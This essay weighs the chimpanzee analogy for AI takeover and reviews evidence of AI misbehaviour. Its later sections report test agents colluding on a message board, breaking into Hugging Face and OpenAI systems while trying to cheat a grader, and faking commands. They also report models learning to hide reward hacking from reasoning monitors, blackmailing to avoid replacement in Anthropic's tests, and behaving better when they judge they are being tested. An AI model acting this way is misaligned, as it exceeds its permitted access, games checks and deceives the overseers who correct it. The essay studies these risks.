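This argument mainly supports the second of the four premises behind the ten-year claim, that a lead in ability would let AI prevail against human opposition. It gives much less support to the third, that AI will act against human wishes or people will hand over the decisions. People decide what happens to gorillas because people have their own purposes and take no instructions from gorillas. A superintelligence that reliably did what people asked would be in a different position, however clever it was. Turing and Good both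 allowed for this, Turing by mentioning that the power could be switched off and Good by mentioning a docile machine. Step 3 assumes that this difference doesn't matter, and critics have good reason to attack the analogy there.

### Means that people cannot foresee

Musk's remark to Ma about understanding leads to a different argument:

1. A much more intelligent side has options that depend on ideas the other side lacks.
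2. Nobody can foresee an option that depends on ideas they lack.
3. AI will be much more intelligent than humans.
4. Therefore AI will have options that humans cannot foresee, and it could use some of them against humans.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar in kind but much larger. The example may understate the problem, since people in 1517 had the same brains as people today and, unlike chimpanzees, could have learned the physics.

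The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer looks at a gap that no amount of teaching could close. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans could never think of, so Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, moves the problem down a level. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short memoirs by the humans. The ants try a different arrangement each time:

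| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only familiar jobs, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and many colonies die |
| Anything, with a reward for killing anteaters | They farm anteaters so that they can release and kill them |
| Study freely, but only give the ants information | They can warn of predators but cannot explain infection |
| Only take actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not develop a cure |
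| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans argues about what that might be |

The anteater farm best illustrates the argument. The humans don't want to harm the ants, and they are doing exactly what earns the reward. But the ants cannot foresee the farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual stories about badly instructed AI, in which people blame themselves for missing an obvious consequence. He suggests that with a real superintelligence, people might never find out what had gone wrong.

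The other memoirs show why strict rules are not an easy solution. When the ants permit only actions they can recognise, they rule out the farm but also the cure for the fungus that is killing them. Conitzer assumes throughout that the humans cooperate, so he is writing more about how to instruct a superintelligence than about how to resist one. Resisting one would presumably be harder, since it would also have reason to hide what it was doing.

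Conitzer doesn't expect every dangerous AI to be this far ahead. He points out that ants could never have set up such an arrangement, and that people create AI, whereas the ants in the story didn't create humans. He also considers that AI might end up only somewhat more intelligent than people, who could then still follow its plans with effort and help. But he sees little reason to be confident of that, and notes that people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it. He finds it more realistic that AI could cause a disaster by being vastly better than people in only some respects, for instance by engineering a deadly organism. The ant analogy would fit that case poorly, because people might fully understand the danger and still be too slow to stop it.

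If the argument is right, the fact that nobody can describe exactly how AI would win is no reason to feel safe. But the argument doesn't show that AI has a way to win, because some things that people think are impossible really are, even for a greater intelligence. A person in 1517 would have been wrong to rule out air conditioning but right to rule out a machine that cooled a house without using energy.

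### A small change in brains

Beddoes's remark about swinging through the trees is closest to the claim that Yudkowsky draws from human evolution:

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains.
2. Humans have vastly more power than chimpanzees.
3. The difference in brains explains the difference in power.
4. Therefore a small change in brains can produce a very large change in power.

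The analogy applies to AI only if AI resembles brains in this respect, so that a modest improvement on human intelligence could bring a very large advantage.

It is debatable whether the difference between human and chimpanzee brains is modest. Yudkowsky puts human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but thinks most of the difference lies in how they work. He is more interested in why human brains grew at all. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%, and more thinking were hardly useful or extra brain tissue hardly improved it, natural selection should favor a smaller brain and leave more energy for other uses, perhaps the immune system. Our ancestors' brains kept growing instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better ways of thinking made a larger brain more worthwhile.

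Whether AI research could feed on itself depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky argues that improvements in intelligence can't have become drastically harder to find during human evolution, because getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls that comparison greatly oversimplified, and admits that very little can be inferred from the record of brain sizes about how large the returns were. The comparison counts against the view that each small gain in intelligence requires an enormous increase in hardware, but it can't be used to calculate a growth rate for AI.

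Scott Alexander described a related point of Yudkowsky's on his former blog, Slate Star Codex. By almost any objective measure, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution involved, the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee is immense and the step from an ordinary person to Einstein is trivial, yet people tend to think of the two as roughly equal. Because the second step is so small, AI that took decades to approach ordinary human ability might pass the best humans soon afterwards.

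The analogy depends on how much of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual brains. In a published discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says he found the argument fairly compelling until he looked at the details, and that he now attributes part of humanity's rise to a sharp cultural change.

### Why the analogy gives no date

These arguments describe what would happen if AI became much more intelligent than people, or how much a small improvement might matter, but none includes a date. Even the point about Einstein concerns only how long AI might take to cross the human range once it got there.

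People who make these arguments have given very different dates. Turing said that if machines did overtake people, it would almost certainly happen "within the next millennium". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to quotations from his paper collected at organism.earth, but no one did. Musk says ten years. In 2013 Yudkowsky said that people would like to know the date of an intelligence explosion but probably can't.

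The history of humans and chimpanzees doesn't help predict the timing either. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time chimpanzees lived largely beyond human influence. AI would presumably turn a lead in intelligence into power much faster, but the reasons for thinking so come from facts about computers, such as how easy it is to copy a program.

A difference between brains also can't be converted into years of AI progress. At the growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the supply of chips quadruples in roughly 14 months. AI has therefore had several increases in hardware proportionally as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains, and none has given it anything like the human lead over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a change in how brains work mattered more than the increase in their size. But nobody knows which improvement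 in AI would be equivalent to that change, or how long it would take to find.

To argue from the analogy that humans will lose control by 2036, Musk also needs his separate forecast that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Suppose, for illustration, that because of the analogy two people both give a 90% chance that humans lose control once AI is far ahead. One gives a 70% chance that AI will be that far ahead by 2036, and the other gives 20%. Leaving aside other ways of losing control, the first should put the chance of losing it by then at no more than 63% (0.9 × 0.7), and the second at no more than 18% (0.9 × 0.2). Only the first can accept the ten-year claim, because they disagree about when AI will be far ahead.

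## Where the chimpanzee analogy breaks down and what survives

Both people in that example concluded from the analogy that humans have a 90% chance of losing control once AI is far ahead of them. Whether the analogy justifies such a high figure depends on why humans became so much more powerful than chimpanzees, and how closely humans' position with AI resembles chimpanzees' position with humans.

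### Brains and culture

In his comparison, Musk attributes human power to intelligence. Many researchers attribute it more to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations because people learn from one another.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared the two explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a person do it. These are the shares of correct responses:

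| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have special skills for learning from others and use these skills to acquire most other human abilities. The researchers think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

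The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they look. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental growth ahead of them, so the test can't separate the later effects of culture from those of a maturing human brain. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 monkeys did about as well as the apes on the same tests, so the tasks may be too coarse to pick up differences in general intelligence. But the children's lead in learning from a demonstration is much too large to dismiss this way.

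The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues more broadly for the importance of culture in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. A commenter in the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises some of his evidence. European explorers died in places where hunter-gatherers knew how to live, and some isolated societies forgot how to make boats when their populations fell too low. Neither failure was caused by a defect in people's brains.

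This affects how much power an AI would gain from being more intelligent than people. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. She also points out that the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society.

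However, AI has culture too, because language models start with much of what humanity has written. It takes 20 or 30 years to raise and train a human expert, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes, and the copy has everything the original learned in training. Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than people at both absorbing knowledge and coordinating. If so, the importance of culture makes AI more dangerous than a simple comparison of brains suggests.

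This reply is only half right at present. Most of what one copy of a model learns on a job is lost when the job ends, unless the copy leaves notes or the developers train a later model on the records. Similarly, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that humans leapt ahead for reasons specific to evolution, in which death wipes out what each generation has learned. But AI companies might see a comparable leap if they find a way for millions of copies to keep and pool what they learn.

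Brains mattered too. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) argues that intelligence, social life and language evolved together, partly because language lets people trade know-how. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which Henrich co-wrote, describes brains as mainly for acquiring, storing and managing useful knowledge. On either account, larger brains and richer culture made each other more valuable.

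### A step that happens only once

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans is one "that cannot be repeated". Humans went from no symbolic language to having one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal. AI might improve on human physics, but it can't go from no physics to some physics, because people already have. Vinding adds that most of this change came long after the first humans appeared, so it came more from interaction between people than from changes in their brains.

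He may well be right that no advance beyond human intelligence corresponds to the invention of language, but a difference of degree can be just as hard to live with. Another commenter in the forum thread imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. The commenter expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few such days, even though the others are no smarter and speak the same language. People could be in that position if very fast AI systems ran most of the world.

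Vinding also disputes that the step from an ordinary person to a genius is tiny. Chess ratings predict who will win. A human beginner is rated about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, and estimates put the best possible play at around 3,600. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. This is good evidence against a sudden jump across the human range, at least in chess. It offers much less reassurance about what happens once computers pass the best humans. The gap between the best human and perfect play is smaller, at roughly 700 points, but a player that far behind wins only about 1.5% of the time.

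### Clever animals that rule nothing

Humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of species, and other pairs don't fit the pattern. AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* argues that more intelligent animals don't generally dominate others. Grace's example is that elephants do not rule gnats. Leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are cleverer. Ravens don't dominate other species either, although *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that they do about as well as apes on cognitive tests.

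Intelligence may bring dominance only above some threshold, perhaps the point at which a species can make weapons better than its rivals' teeth and claws, or can accumulate knowledge. That would explain why elephants and ravens don't dominate despite their intelligence. But then humans are the only example of the rule that "the more intelligent species decides". Humans and AI would also both be above the threshold, and nobody knows whether there is another one higher up.

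Conflicts between human societies are probably a better guide, because both sides have language and technology. Peoples with better weapons and organisation have often conquered others without being more intelligent. These cases support Musk's conclusion better than chimpanzees do, but they also show how much the outcome depends on other factors. The Spanish, for example, conquered the Aztecs with the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

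A less intelligent side can also win by committing itself. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a cleverer opponent, who can then only swerve or crash. Governments could try something similar with AI, for instance by setting data centres to shut down automatically after a serious breach. For this to work, the AI would have to believe that nobody would override the shutdown, and people would have to accept the disruption it caused. An AI might also make commitments of its own.

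### Intelligence and power

Kapoor and Narayanan think the word "intelligence" causes much of the confusion. In their original essay, they argue that intelligence is too poorly defined to rank species by, and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their ancestors did before technology, yet they can change the planet's climate.

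In these terms, the argument that people will lose control has two steps. First, AI becomes more capable and so gains power. Then, once it has enough power, people lose control. Those who fear superintelligence mostly expect the first step and hope to give powerful AI the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather stop capable AI from getting the power. They would give each system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and install automatic cut-offs. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

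The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out the fact that AI systems get most of their access from people, whereas humans never needed permission from chimpanzees. AI systems can't own property, vote or hold office unless people let them, and the money they earn goes to their owners.

But capability can itself lead to power. An AI that is good enough at hacking can take access that nobody gave it, and people will be eager to give more access to one that is good enough at making money. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's assumption that people can control AI without new technical breakthroughs. Kapoor and Narayanan also leave military AI out of their analysis, and generals may find it harder than anyone else to refuse power to a system that wins battles.

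### People make AI

People design AI systems, train them, test them and choose which ones to keep, whereas chimpanzees did none of this with humans. The argument that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees does not account for this difference.

Dogs may be a better comparison. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and that people have in a sense selected dogs to live among them. Selection can therefore produce an animal that pays close attention to what people want. But dog breeders were far more intelligent than their dogs and could see how the dogs behaved. Breeding would have worked much less well if dogs had been able to recognise the breeder's visits, as AI models often recognise tests, and behave well only then.

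As Richard Ngo says in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, people also design AI less thoroughly than the word "design" suggests, because training does most of the designing. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton has compared AI to a cute tiger cub. Whoever raises the cub has a lot of influence over it while it is small, but needs to be very sure how it will behave once it grows up.

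Even so, this objection weakens Musk's argument more than any of the others, because it means the outcome depends on how well training and testing work. Researchers can study and improve both, whereas chimpanzees had no comparable way to shape humans.

### AI's need for people

AI depends on people to make its chips, maintain its data centres and run the power stations that supply them. Humans have never depended on chimpanzees in this way. An AI that killed everyone, or caused them all to stop working, would soon shut down unless robots could do the work instead. The robots would have to mine and refine metals, repair the grid and run chip factories, which rely on many specialised suppliers.

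People might not be able to use an AI's dependence on them to stay in charge. For most of history, farmers grew the food that kings and soldiers ate but had little say in how the kings ruled. Workers have power over those who need them only if enough of them refuse to work at the same time. An AI could pay or persuade people to keep working, and many might not know they were working for it. People also depend on computers, so switching off every data centre would hurt hospitals, banks and food suppliers.

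The objection is therefore a stronger argument against extinction than against loss of control. Before AI could do without people, robots would have to improve enormously, and companies would then have to build huge numbers of them. That is a good reason to doubt that AI could do without people in the next three years, and some reason to doubt it even by 2036. But AI could escape people's control while still depending on them, just as a government can depend on taxpayers without being controlled by them.

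### A gap that opens by degrees

People can use each generation of AI to understand and check the next, whereas chimpanzees had no such help in keeping up with humans. Grace points out that this makes "human level" a moving target, since AI has to compete with people who have the latest tools. Kapoor and Narayanan go further and say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. They suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

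They admit that chess is an exception. A grandmaster who works with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends. They think few important tasks are like this, and predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. But advanced mathematics may already be becoming another exception. According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, does not yet fully understand some of the key steps Claude supplied. He can still rely on them because programs far simpler than Claude checked and confirmed every one. This shows that a weaker system can check a stronger one, but only where a program can test whether the work is correct.

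Elsewhere, another AI or a person has to do the checking. In experiments, weaker judges have often assessed stronger models usefully, especially when they had help such as hearing both sides of an argument, but the benefit has varied a lot between tasks.

A long chain of checks is also fragile. Suppose people check one model, which checks a better one, and so on through ten generations. If each check has a 95% chance of being sound (an invented figure), the whole chain has only about a 60% chance of being sound (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). People could repeat checks and repair a failed link if they noticed the failure and had time, but during an intelligence explosion they might have to get through several generations in a year.

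Yudkowsky worries instead that small improvements can change an AI's behaviour abruptly. An AI that can hide most of what it does has reason to wait before misbehaving, because people would catch it, but a slightly better one that can hide everything no longer has that reason. The last well-behaved generation might therefore give no warning that the next one will misbehave.

### What evolution was selecting for

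In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued against inferring from human evolution that AI will suddenly leap ahead. Evolution favoured chimpanzees that survived and left offspring, which for a chimpanzee has little to do with science, technology or the other abilities that made humans powerful. A fairly simple change could therefore have brought a huge gain in abilities that evolution had never selected for. AI developers, however, are always trying to make their systems more useful. They should pick up such gains as they go, so that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI comes first.

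Ngo finds this plausible but isn't convinced. He asks why other animals never developed much culture, and gives a 45% chance that the main reason is Christiano's, that evolution did not directly select for it. He gives 40% to the possibility that culture is simply not much use until a species is good at other things. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it lasts for about ten copies on average, but at 95% it lasts for about 20. A small gain in accuracy thus doubles how long knowledge survives. (He gives the remaining 15% to culture being too complicated for other animals.)

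Something similar could happen with AI agents, whatever their developers are aiming for. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%.

Ngo adds that developers can miss important ideas, just as evolution did. For example, most of the field gave up on neural networks for years after an influential book criticised them in 1969. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critic named Rohin replied that even clumsy developers keep the systems that turn out to be more useful, whereas evolution did not select animals for their ability to build a civilisation.

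Progress since 2018 has mostly gone as Christiano expected. AI has improved very fast, but along fairly steady trends, and no model has surpassed its predecessor by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees. That counts against a sudden leap, but it doesn't rule out a quick takeover. Even the gradual progress Christiano predicted was much faster than any mainstream forecast, as Ngo noted at the time, and Christiano now warns of a takeover within three years.

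### When the less capable direct the more capable

People often have some control over others who know far more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, a board of directors knows less about the business than its managers, and voters know less about taxes than the officials who design them.

Each arrangement works for several reasons. The patient can sue the surgeon or get a second opinion, and the surgeon almost always wants the operation to succeed. The board can dismiss the managers, usually pays them partly in shares so they gain when the owners do, and hires outside auditors to check the accounts. Voters learn about officials' mistakes mainly from opposition parties and journalists, who benefit from exposing them, and a government must by law leave office when it loses an election. These checks sometimes fail, as when Enron's executives hid its debts from investors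 for years before the company collapsed in 2001. But they work well enough for people to trust strangers with their savings and their lives.

Law can restrain AI only indirectly. It deters people because they fear losing money, freedom or reputation, and there is no good reason to expect the threat of prison to deter a computer program. Governments can punish the company that built the program, which should make the company more careful. Developers can also test thousands of copies of a system, retrain it or delete it, which no employer can do with an employee. These powers are stronger than any contract or court while they last, but developers would lose them if the system copied itself to computers elsewhere.

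Shared motives are harder to establish with AI. A surgeon didn't have to learn from scratch that death is bad, and she lives in the same society as her patients. Developers have to produce shared motives in an AI through training and then find out whether they succeeded. Doing this is the alignment problem, so an argument that the problem will be solved can't assume that AI will share our motives.

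Having rivals report each other's faults may be the practice that carries over best to AI. A company could have models from several developers examine each other's work and reward the models for finding real problems. But two AI models are less independent than two surgeons, and they may share the same faults, as Amodei warned about AI monitors.

The gap is also narrow in all three human cases. The surgeon knows more about surgery, but the patient may know more about law or money, and each can usually follow an explanation. On AXRP, Christiano called the comparison of a misaligned AI to a bad employee "not that bad". He expected some compromise if an AI wanted one thing and humanity another, but thought it might be very unfavourable to people if the AI was much more competent.

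Grace observes that the usual argument for an AI takeover would apply almost word for word to corporations. They can do things far beyond any individual, their aims differ from the public's, and they seek power, but people have kept them more or less under control. This shows that the argument needs more than superior ability and different aims. But a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go home. That protection would disappear if AI agents replaced most of the staff.

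Hinton's example has the widest gap. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". Rogelberg reports that Hinton therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. He thinks a superintelligence that cared about people in this way would not want to lose the instinct, because it would not want them to die.

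The mother needs no law and no rival to make her look after the baby. Evolution gave her the motive, and nobody yet knows how to give a reliable equivalent to AI. There is also a problem with the word "controlled". A baby can get itself fed by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, and it can't dismiss its mother if she treats it badly. If Hinton's plan worked perfectly, people would be safe and would have no way to take control back. The ten-year claim would be true, in a world much like the comfortable one that Musk predicts. (Babies do at least grow up and take charge of their own lives.)

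### What is left of the three claims

The claim about small changes in brains is the weakest of the three that people draw from chimpanzees. Much of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees built up through culture, long after human brains had reached their present size, and evolution was selecting for something else. Human evolution shows that a modest change can open up many abilities at once, since the same kind of brain that made hand axes later designed nuclear reactors, but it gives no reason to think that the next modest change in AI will do the same.

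The claim that the more intelligent species decides what happens to the other holds only under certain conditions. Intelligence gave humans power over chimpanzees because it came with shared knowledge, cooperation in large numbers and aims of their own, and because humans needed nothing from chimpanzees. AI is likely to share knowledge and cooperate in large numbers too. It may or may not have aims that conflict with people's, and it will probably need people for years.

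The claim that survives best is that a much more intelligent side has options nobody can foresee. The main argument against it is culture. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Ramez Naam similarly argues that people could use physics to calculate the limits of what even a computer built from an entire solar system could compute. But knowing those limits doesn't let people predict what the computer would do within them. A chess player who understands every rule, and knows that a chess computer will obey them, still can't predict how it will win. The claim also doesn't depend on biology, so the differences between AI and apes hardly affect it.

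People would therefore probably lose a conflict with AI that was far more capable than they were, pursued its own aims and no longer needed their help. Under those conditions, a 90% chance that people lose control is reasonable, and it is more than high enough to satisfy the second premise of the ten-year claim. Without them, 90% is too high, and the chimpanzee analogy provides no evidence that any of the three conditions will hold by 2036.

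## Whether AI systems act against their developers' wishes

One of those conditions, that AI pursues its own aims, is close to the third premise of the ten-year claim, and researchers can already look for signs of it in existing systems. The most important evidence comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the test.

### The Hugging Face incident

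The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. An agent gets software with a particular weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test from 7 July. It had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by its public products, to measure the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

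Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later reviewed what followed. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents under test never found the board.

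Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the right answer to any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked, but none of this improved their scores.

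OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a cluster of research computers. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face a day later and announced it on 21 July.

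OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to discover agents using a message board in an earlier run of the same test, but the staff decided to let the run continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service that carried the messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing.

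### What the agents' reasoning shows

The reviewers had about 1,300 records that included the reasoning that agents wrote before acting. This is unusually direct evidence about motives, although a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its behaviour. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 cited getting access to the grader or information about it as a reason, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents.

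Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The agent that found working Hugging Face passwords also vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, because it considered this manipulation. But no agent alerted a human, and the reviewers found at most six that considered doing so.

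Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results, so that others could learn about the grader. Others pressed reluctant agents to go through with these experiments. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate when it gave them a tool for it, and it thinks the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work separately. This weakens the hope that billions of agents with separate tasks would keep each other in check. In July, over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it.

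About 7% of the records contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Those the reviewers found were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated grader. There was little sign of agents trying to deceive people.

These findings come from only six days' work at OpenAI. The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three reviewers, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The reviewers noticed no lies in the analysis, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have detected any.

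OpenAI also set the scope and could remove confidential information. The reviewers took no payment and said that OpenAI had withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some of their drafting decisions. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

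### OpenAI's conclusions and changes

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and, in its technical report, an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The company's own evidence from training makes the incident look less like an outlier. In May, an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task could not open some linked files, so it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer to change the time, and training rewarded it for doing so. Attempts of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

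OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to build a monitor that catches an incident its designers have already studied.

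### How close it came to a takeover attempt

Christiano and Wiblin note that, unlike AIs attempting a takeover, the agents in the incident neither saw people as obstacles nor wanted to take over. The records support both points. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait. They seem not to have considered that somebody was trying to stop them. The agent that had coordinated much of the cheating lost interest in Hugging Face once it found no connection to its own test, whereas an AI that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to stay.

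In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra compares the attack with the cheating known six months earlier and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months. The operation might then draw in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research.

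Her percentage is an impression, and it is little guide to how hard the remaining part would be. The agents' lack of hostility may be a smaller gap than their lack of a wider aim. They tried to deceive an automated grader because they thought it could stop them from passing, and Cotra points out that they could easily have concentrated on human investigators instead. A wider aim would be a bigger change, since passing a test doesn't require control of a government. Agents would need to pursue scores across many tasks and over long periods, or come to value access and resources for their own sake. There was a hint of the second in July, when 66 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords. OpenAI says some stopped reasoning about their own tasks altogether.

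### Why punishing cheating can teach concealment

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the developers did not want. A decade ago, OpenAI described a program that learned to earn points in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Modern models more often look up the answers or tamper with the test.

As a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* points out, punishing cheating while still rewarding finished tasks favours the cheats that graders miss. Suppose a task is impossible, and a grader gives 1 point for a pass, 0 for an honest failure and −1 for cheating that it catches. If it catches a share *c* of the cheating, the average score from cheating is

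(1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*.

Training discourages crude cheats because the grader catches them 95% of the time, so they score −0.9 on average. But the grader catches subtle cheats only 5% of the time, so they average 0.9, much more than honesty scores.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by making the program quit before the tests had run. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of instances of two common cheats when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then penalized a model in training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training helped, but after more of it the model still cheated at a substantial rate and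 no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning, so the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

So a falling rate of detected cheating may mean that a model has become more honest or that it has become better at hiding its cheating. One possible remedy is to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, which OpenAI now does more often. In the example above, an honest report that earned a full point would score higher than even the subtle cheat. But the grader has to identify correctly which tasks are broken, or models will learn to give up on hard ones.

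### The blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which reports experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known experiment, a model managing email at an invented company read that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

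The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures do not estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no such case outside the laboratory. But the experiments did show that models from different companies could choose to harm someone without being told to, often after acknowledging that it was wrong.

Anthropic has since reported that none of its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards blackmailed anyone in this test. It had trained them to behave better in such situations, and that training may well have worked. But the experiment is now well known, and a model trained on descriptions of it could recognise the set-up within a few emails.

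### When a model knows that it is being tested

Anthropic's original experiments show why this matters. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It tried blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. (It may have judged the less tempting versions to be tests, so the belief might not explain the whole difference.)

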